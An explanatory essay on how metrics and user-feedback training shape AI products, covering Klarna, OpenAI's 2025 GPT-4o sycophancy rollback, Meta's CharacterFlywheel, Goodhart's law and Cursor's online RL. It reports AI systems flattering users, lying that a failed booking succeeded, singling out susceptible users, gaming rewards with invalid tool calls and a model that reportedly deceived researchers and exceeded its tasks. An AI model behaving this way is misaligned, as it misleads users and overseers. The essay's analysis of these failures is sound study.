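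Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year while it built up its AI, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company started recruiting so that customers could always reach a person.

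The reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. The new scheme had two freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski later said on an earnings call that the chatbot was doing the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported.

Both sets of statements can be true, because the number of agents replaced and the money saved measure volume and cost, and a company can do well on both while its service declines. The drop from 11 minutes to 2 could mean that the chatbot solved problems quickly or that customers soon left the conversation without a solution. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot in 2024, found that it recited documentation and soon passed the conversation to human support, though he praised it for not making things up.

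The satisfaction scores and repeat inquiries are harder to dismiss because they are closer to what customers experienced. But if the chatbot took the simple requests and left the disputes to people, it should have scored higher than they did, so a tie would be disappointing. The fall in repeat inquiries depends on how long Klarna waited for a repeat inquiry and whether it counted customers who tried another channel. Siemiatkowski blamed the weight given to cost but didn't say which measure of quality fell, so the case doesn't show which of the 2024 figures misled the company, if any did.

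### Accepted and surviving code

When a coding assistant suggests code, the developer either accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing, which gives a quick signal of whether the suggestion was useful. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. It counts a suggestion as accepted even if the code was only half right and the developer took it because editing is quicker than typing, then rewrote most of it or deleted it when the tests failed.

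A team can distinguish these cases by checking how much of the accepted code is still in the file after a fixed interval. This is a better measure, but the ratio of kept to accepted code can also mislead. Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 suggestions, and developers accept 300 and keep 240. A new version hides lower-confidence suggestions, so it shows only 500, and developers accept 200 and keep 180. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 40%, and the share of accepted suggestions that developers keep rises from 80% to 90%, but developers get a quarter fewer usable suggestions. They may well prefer the new version anyway, because they have 440 fewer useless suggestions to read, so neither rate shows whether they are better off.

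Code can survive because it is correct or because nobody has checked it. In Shen and Tamkin's study, AI help left developers worse at reading and debugging code, which would make them less likely to notice code they should have deleted. Developers also sometimes remove good code because the plan for the project has changed. When an agent writes a whole change, a developer may accept hundreds of lines at once, so a single acceptance is weak evidence that any particular line is good.

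The choice of success metric could have changed the conclusion of the GitHub Copilot test described earlier. The fall in dismissed suggestions was statistically significant before a correction for multiple metrics, but not after it. If the team had chosen dismissals as its only success metric, it would have needed no correction and could have reported a significant improvement, even though the estimates for accepted and kept code were slightly negative.

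### Satisfaction scored by another model

Few people press a thumbs-up button or answer a survey, so a company may have a second model estimate each user's satisfaction, usually by reading the conversation and writing a score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BoRP*, a paper from Alibaba, that written scores bunch in the middle of the scale, cost too much to produce for every conversation and depend on the format of the second model's answer. One model's agreement with human experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.57 when it gave only a score to 0.25 when it had to explain its reasoning first. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

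BoRP uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text, instead of its written answer. It gives the model the same conversation with two endings, one awarding the top score of 5 and the other the bottom score of 1, and subtracts one hidden state from the other. Both versions share the conversation's topic and wording, so the subtraction should largely cancel them and leave the model's internal response to the idea that the conversation went well.

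To turn this difference into a score, Sun and colleagues used it to find unusually good and bad conversations among unlabelled ones. A larger model compared the two kinds and drafted a scoring guide from 1 to 5, to which the company's staff added their own criteria. Human experts then used the guide to score 700 real sessions, and agreed closely with each other (alpha above 0.90). The researchers trained a simple regression to predict the experts' scores from the hidden states. Because most of those scores were middling, they sampled the extremes more heavily during training. Without this, agreement with the experts dropped from 0.80 to 0.62.

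On sessions held back from training, BoRP reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.80, against 0.73 for Qwen3-Max, a much larger model that wrote its scores out. A smaller version of BoRP matched Qwen3-Max's 0.73 at less than a thirtieth of the cost, about $4 per 100,000 sessions compared with $124. The version that reached 0.80 costs more to run than the smaller one.

BoRP also made A/B tests slightly more sensitive. Alibaba already reduced noise by using data on each user from before an experiment. Replacing a yes-or-no measure of satisfaction with BoRP's scores lowered the variance by a further 4.5%, so a test needs about 4.5% fewer users for the same precision. Sun and colleagues report that the combination reliably detects tiny improvements that yes-or-no metrics miss, but the gain seems too small to make that likely.

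A more basic problem with BoRP is that the 700 satisfaction labels came from experts who read transcripts with a scoring guide, not from the users themselves. The guide came partly from a language model, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it may have inherited that model's biases. They also expect BoRP to work less well on single exchanges in which the user gives no feedback, which is where a company most needs help judging whether the user was satisfied.

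On a public dataset with separate human ratings for different qualities, BoRP's agreement with those ratings was 0.70 for verbosity and 0.75 for complexity but only 0.50 for correctness. The written scores did no better on correctness, so both methods share this weakness. The weakness matters because users can be very satisfied with a wrong answer. Ivanova recalls that Air Canada had to pay a customer $880 after its chatbot made up a refund policy. The transcript alone would have given a model little basis for scoring that conversation below one in which the same promise was true.

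### Offline scores and live engagement

A new model can do better on prepared tests without improving any of the live counts. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, a paper from Google, calls this the "eval-engagement gap" and describes it as a common challenge, particularly on platforms for businesses. The paper doesn't measure the gap on real users. The study at Meta by Li and colleagues comes closer. Its raw offline score often pointed in the wrong direction, even though the team had trained it to predict return visits. There is even less reason to expect an ordinary quality test to match engagement, since it isn't trained to predict it.

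Tribbia's contribution is a way to estimate how quality affects engagement when everyone gets a new model at once and the company can't keep a control group on the old one. A plain before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the model with those of advertising, press coverage and the season. The method instead compares people who use the same version for different tasks. Each person's exposure to quality is a weighted average:

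exposure = Σ (share of the person's use in a task category × the model's quality score in that category)

In Tribbia's example, the latest model scores 4.41 for coding and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who uses it 80% for coding and 20% for writing has an exposure, or average score weighted by use, of 4.28. Someone with the opposite habits has an exposure of 3.90. If quality matters, the first person should become more active relative to the second. The shares come from the first seven weeks and stay fixed, because people may move towards tasks where a model has improved.

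Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks and three model versions, with a known effect of quality built in. The method recovered 81% to 88% of the effect on active days, and a correction for imprecise usage shares brought the estimate to 102%. A simpler analysis that ignored the model version recovered 63%. But for the risk that a user leaves, the uncorrected estimate was 36% too large, and the correction made it 58% too large.

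These results show that the arithmetic can work when its assumptions hold. On real data, the method works only if programmers' and writers' engagement followed similar trends apart from the effect of the model's quality. That is doubtful if, say, employers are pushing programmers to use AI. The simulation was built so that quality raises activity, so it can't show whether better models make real people more active.

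Tribbia blames the gap largely on the difficulty of running long experiments. That would explain why companies miss benefits that build up slowly, but Bing's bug suggests that the metric itself can also be at fault. Suppose an update lets the homework tutor explain fractions so clearly that pupils need eight messages instead of twelve. Its offline score rises, but messages per pupil fall by a third, which wrongly makes the update look like a failure. The team would see a similar gap if its offline tests covered competition maths while its pupils struggled with fractions, but then it would need to replace the tests instead of the message count.

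## What happened when ChatGPT's metrics and its testers disagreed?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well on nearly everything the company measured, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was wrong. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) both describe the decision in detail. The 2025 , Hill and Valentino-DeVries account draws on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

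### From candidates to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them with some users. Four employees told the Times that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

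HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told the Times that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going, and it praised and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on 24 April and finishing the next day.

Complaints began right away. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to the post-mortem, the update also had more harmful effects, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback,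 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI rolled back only one version, to a March release called GG, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. But GG flattered people too. In a post quoted by Fortune, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG was presumably also the control version in the April A/B test, in which case the test compared one flattering model with another. A guardrail metric that only checks whether a change makes things worse has the same limitation, since it can't detect a fault that the current version already has.

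### Which checks could block a launch

OpenAI's post-mortem describes four kinds of checks before a release.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Proxy for how useful the model is | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model comes across in conversation | Informal judgement | "Slightly off" |
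| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also answers on topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch | Among the best candidates |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Evidence of how users respond | Users liked it |

OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block launches. The guardrails that could block a launch therefore mainly protected against deliberate misuse, and offered little protection to ordinary users whom the model harmed by pleasing them.

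OpenAI's launch process did not include a sycophancy evaluation, even though its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of the launch process either. Lack of a method would be a poor excuse, because Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

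The A/B test couldn't fill the gap. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, a side-by-side choice shows that they preferred it to another, and a return visit shows that they kept using ChatGPT. None of these shows whether the reply's praise was deserved or whether the person went on to make a bad decision. A larger test of the same kind might only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked HH.

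A longer test might have helped if people got tired of the flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But the public complaints came within two days, so time alone doesn't explain why the test group reacted so differently. One possible reason is that people stop enjoying a compliment once they see screenshots of ChatGPT giving it to everyone else, which rarely happens when only a small group has the new version. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user may have kept liking HH. Neither account gives usage figures for the days when everyone had it.

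### How the flattery got into the model

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

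The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. To see how that can mislead, suppose the existing reward signals score a frank reply 3 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes reduces that lead by 2 points. With either change alone, the frank reply still wins by 1 point. With both, the flattering reply wins by 1 point, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

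In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model, which scores responses, to predict users' clicks, and that this score was too easy to raise. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down out of frustration, usually because something went wrong, but it's less clear what they are rewarding when they click thumbs-up.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment, and neither the company nor the Times describes retraining the model without the new signal to test it. If the explanation is right, it also weakens the A/B result. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks and then used those clicks to judge it, so a good score partly reflected the success of the training.

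### Did the metrics overrule the testers?

The usual reading is that OpenAI trusted its metrics over its expert testers. The software developer Simon Willison called this the biggest miss, and OpenAI largely agrees. In its post-mortem, OpenAI says it had to choose whether to launch the update on good evaluations and A/B results or hold it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers".

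The two accounts differ on what the testers had flagged. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that some felt the model was slightly off. In the Times's more damaging account, three employees said that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if people discussed flattery among themselves but testers recorded only a vague unease in the formal review. OpenAI has a reason to prefer the vaguer version, and employees may remember their doubts as clearer than they were. Still, three people reported a detail as specific as a dedicated channel, so part of the company had probably identified the fault before the launch.

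An earlier warning had come from outside the company in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Neither account reports that anyone connected those emails with the review of HH.

Lambert is more sympathetic to the decision. He estimates that such a review involves hundreds of signals, nearly all of which looked good here. He writes that slightly weird models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is off about them. Suppose testers feel uneasy about eight updates and only two turn out to be harmful. Blocking all eight would hold back six good updates to stop two bad ones, which could still be worthwhile if the bad ones do enough harm. But OpenAI didn't report in its post-mortem how often its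 testers had been uneasy about models that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how seriously it should have taken their comment that this model felt "slightly off".

Instead of launching or shelving the update, OpenAI could have spent a few days checking the testers' concern. It could have taken 500 replies from each version and asked people who didn't know which was which to mark unearned praise. If they had found it in 20% of GG's replies and 30% of HH's, the gap would have been more than three times its standard error, and the launch meeting would have had a measurement of what the testers had sensed. Later that year, OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5 when it measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from an A/B test. The testers' unease was enough to justify a short delay, even if they weren't certain or couldn't name the problem precisely.

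### The changes OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

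OpenAI did add the sycophancy evaluations. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model in August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model on prepared conversations, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the result on prepared conversations isn't fully independent of training, but the drop in live conversations is good evidence of a real improvement.

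Evaluations for related harms took longer. In May OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance as one of the dangers of a sycophantic model, but GPT-5 launched in August without a finished evaluation for it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports new tests of the August model. Only 51% of its answers complied with OpenAI's policies on the emotional-reliance test and 27% on the mental-health test, while an updated model scored 98% and 93%. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August figures overstate how often ordinary conversations went wrong, but they do show a weakness that no launch metric covered.

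By November these tests were part of the standard review before a launch, but a worse score did not necessarily stop one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on both tests. Live measurements also suggested that it did worse on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence, because bad replies are very rare and the A/B tests were fairly small. Under Spotify's launch rule, a guardrail metric with this result would fail unless the allowed margin were wide enough to cover the uncertainty, and OpenAI's document gives no margin. The launch may have been reasonable, since GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August model, but OpenAI evidently weighed these results against other considerations.

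In 2026 OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored lower on the emotional-reliance evaluation. It said the declines weren't statistically significant, which doesn't rule out a real decline. OpenAI also looked for an increase in undesirable replies during live experiments, found none, and said it would investigate why the offline and live results differed.

The best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch is from September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's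 *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). By cancelling it, OpenAI gave up what should have been a major improvement in working without human help. Deception was on the company's 2025 list of concerns that could block a launch. But it is much easier to cancel a model because it tried to deceive researchers than because testers have a vague feeling about a model that users love. None of these cases shows what OpenAI would do if it faced the April decision again.

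Some of the behaviour that had bothered Model Behavior also came back in another form. TechRound reports that in March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI described the change in its release notes, as it had promised to do for such updates. But the phrases had already reached users, and ending a reply with a cliffhanger is an obvious way to get another message.

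### Usage goals and user signals

In early 2023, Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. One goal in a linked memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report the memo's other goals, which may have included a countermetric.

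OpenAI's defence is that it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This is often true, but HH had a higher daily return rate than the alternatives, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some of the extra visits may have been due to real improvements, such as better memory. The return rate can't show on its own that engagement is healthy, because it counts those visits and the ones due to flattery alike.

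Lambert rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He says that for the leading people who train models' behaviour at AI companies, retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He may well be right, but a usage goal can affect a model without the trainers thinking about it. If a company chooses between candidate models partly by how often users return, it will tend to choose the one with traits that bring people back, even if nobody intended those traits.

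In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he wanted a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) reported that the memo called for "better use of user signals", meaning training data from users' choices and clicks. The memo also said that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer.

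People involved in training told the Journal that OpenAI called one such method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. The only new signal the post-mortem had discussed was thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI had been training GPT-4o heavily on user preferences since before its release in May 2024, and the clicks added to an existing pressure to please. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The effect on daily active users was large, and one person who worked on the model called it a "'wow' bump".

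OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The memo doesn't contradict that, since a company can use feedback more without letting it dominate. But in the same article, the Journal reported that executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, for more time to improve it. The Journal didn't say that those employees had safety concerns.

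The Journal's sources also said that pre-release versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But they said an anonymous version did far better than expected when the company put it on LM Arena.

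## What changes when a model is trained on the signals that judge it?

GPT-4o's high score on LM Arena was partly a sign that its training had worked, because both the leaderboard and the training rewarded answers that people preferred. The same is true whenever a company judges a model by a number it trained the model to raise.

When the homework team compares two versions of its tutor by message count, it uses the count only to choose between them. People wrote both versions with pupils' learning in mind. Suppose the team instead trains the tutor by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the pupil writes back. A good question earns the reward, but so does half an explanation, or a mistake that the pupil has to point out. Training reinforces whatever gets a reply most reliably, whether or not the pupil learns anything.

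### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways measures fail when they become targets: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

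Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a change's measured effect is its true effect plus random error, and true effects and errors are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. The best guess for the true effect is half the measured one. A team that tries twenty versions of the tutor and picks the one with the largest measured gain, say 4%, should expect a gain of about 2% after launch. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is probably the easiest to correct for, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, because a team that knows how noisy its tests are can shrink its estimates.

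In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the metric beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. In StudentBench's maths sessions, students who sent more messages did more correct practice, but their message counts were within the ordinary range. If a team trained its tutor until students sent five times as many, most of the extra messages might come from students who were stuck.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a team moves a metric in a way that bypasses the goal. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from a workshop participant. Past experiments may show that changes that raise engagement at seven days also raise it at 60 days, so a team could try to increase seven-day return by sending a notification every seven days. But the earlier changes presumably gave people a reason to come back, and a notification only reminds them to, so engagement at 60 days may not rise. *Scaling Laws for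 Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different goals exploits the metric. If a company pays a supplier for every conversation that its chatbot resolves, and silence counts as a resolution, the supplier earns more by making human agents hard to reach. A model in training could also exploit the metric by deliberately manipulating its score. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models it studied as too weak to do this but warned that later ones might be able to.

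The harm from over-optimising a metric depends on how badly the metric can be wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how common very large mismatches between metric and goal are (the tail of the distribution). For a chatbot, a few kinds of reply that earn far more approval than they deserve, such as lavish praise, could be enough to cause damage, because hard optimisation will train the model to produce them.

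### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, with the stated goal of raising engagement breadth and depth:

breadth = (1/n) × Σ (periods in which user *i* was active ÷ periods in the test)

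depth = Σ Sᵢ ÷ (number of users with Sᵢ > 0)

Here n is the number of users in the group, and Sᵢ is a user's total engagement during the test, such as messages sent. Suppose a group has 100 users and the test lasts seven days. Forty people chat, on 140 person-days in all, and send 800 messages. Breadth is 140/700, or 20%, and depth is 800/40, or 20 messages. Suppose a new version drives away ten light users, who would each have chatted on one day and sent two messages. Breadth drops to 18.6%, but depth rises by 30%, to 780/30, or 26 messages, even though fewer people chat and they send fewer messages in total. A team therefore needs to read the two numbers together.

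Meta couldn't train on these numbers directly, because no formula shows how a small adjustment to the model changes the number of days on which people come back. It used reward models as stand-ins. Annotators compared two replies to the same conversation and picked the more engaging one, and the main reward model learned a score *r* for each reply such that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

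When a reward model scores one response 1 point above another, that lead should mean a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. In practice, on live annotation chats collected after its training data, Meta's reward model typically picked the annotators' choice only 50% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Meta kept retraining it on new comparisons, which restored some of the accuracy.

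Meta also trained models to predict five user signals: whether the person continues the conversation within ten minutes, reacts with a heart, clicks thumbs-up, clicks thumbs-down or writes feedback. Meta found these signals unsuitable as direct rewards. People often click thumbs-up on the final answer but not on a clarifying question, so the signal favours long answers over questions. They also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. *CharacterFlywheel* links this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.

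Meta still used its predictions of whether users would continue chatting or give a thumbs-up to help choose training examples. It generated several replies to real conversations, ranked them, and trained on the best ones. This is gentler than direct reinforcement, but it still favours replies that keep people chatting, so a character that persuades someone to go to bed would score badly on the ten-minute signal.

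### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Before each release, Meta calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. It calculated separate rates for prompts from real users and from internal testers, then ran a seven-day A/B test.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
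| 8 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta reports gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Six of the eight versions gained on both measures, though Meta counts seven in its summary. It includes version 8, whose estimated breadth fell slightly, by an amount small enough to be due to chance.

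Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the worst depth result. Training had pushed it towards replies that the reward model scored highly but unreliably, a failure known as extremal Goodhart. The low win rate on internal traffic was a warning, because a real improvement should have raised that rate too.

Meta then adopted a ceiling of 65% for win rates, with 60% as the ideal. The evidence for this ceiling is weak. Version 11 had exceeded it and done very well. *CharacterFlywheel* says that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limits, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth. The gap between the two win rates is a better way to identify the failure, version 12, where it was 27 points, compared with no more than 11 for any other version. But neither rule has been tested much, because there was only one failure.

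The A/B test exposed version 12 because it measured engagement itself rather than the reward model's prediction of it. The same test would not expose a version that raised engagement by making people's lives worse. For that, Meta would need guardrails that measure something else, and those it describes cover:

- **Safety and privacy:** automated classifiers, review by people who try to provoke bad behaviour, and filters on conversations.
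- **Following instructions:** false refusals, and violations of a character's description, which fell from 26.6% of replies in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.
- **Style:** length, lists, emojis, repeated phrases and preachy tone.
- **General ability:** standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding.
- **Overfitting:** the win-rate limits.

None of these measures users' wellbeing, even though *CharacterFlywheel* lists wellbeing among the things the conversations centre on. The closest is "positive sentiment", which rates the tone of the character's replies, not how the person feels. Meta may collect wellbeing data elsewhere, but wellbeing has no reported role in choosing a version. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for people's wellbeing, offers a likely reason. Companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes, and those outcomes are hard to turn into the frequent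 signals that training needs.

The style checks also show that preventing a reward model from scoring a feature may not stop that feature from becoming more common. Meta removed all emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied and amplified the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

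### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied the direct approach that Meta avoided. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated a cycle of conversation, rating and training until the ratings stopped improving.

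Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded agreement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

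The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the trained model talked people out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training.

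Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so their experiment can't show how often this would happen in a real product. Later evidence from real products makes the basic mechanism more credible. OpenAI partly blamed a thumbs-up reward for GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and Meta found the same bias in its users' clicks. The more alarming result, that a model singled out susceptible people, has been found only in the laboratory. Neither OpenAI's post-mortem nor *CharacterFlywheel* reports this behaviour, but neither describes a test that would detect it.

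### Coding assistants that learn from live reactions

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on what developers do with its suggestions. Its Tab model proposes the next edit while someone types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

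0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with about a fifth fewer interruptions. This looks like a real improvement, and it came from training on the same signal used to judge the product.

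In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company says it can release a version trained on users' live reactions as often as every five hours, after checking it on offline evaluations. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes.

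Cursor's model, Composer, has to issue tool calls in a valid format to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

The other loophole looked more like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A developer would welcome some of those questions, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the share of replies with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

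Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas developers who need working code will object, and their complaints expose the exploit. This is a good argument for code, because faulty code often fails quickly. It is weaker for a chatbot, since people who enjoy flattery have no reason to report it. Even at Cursor, it was a chart of editing rates, in effect a countermetric, that exposed the excess questions. The argument also relies on the doubtful assumption that the reward captures what users want.

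Small choices in how software records a reaction can create similar gaps. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source example of code completion, a suggestion counts as accepted only if the developer presses Tab within ten seconds. If a developer reads a long suggestion carefully and accepts it after eleven seconds, it counts as a rejection in training. Training could then favour short, familiar-looking code over better code that takes longer to check.

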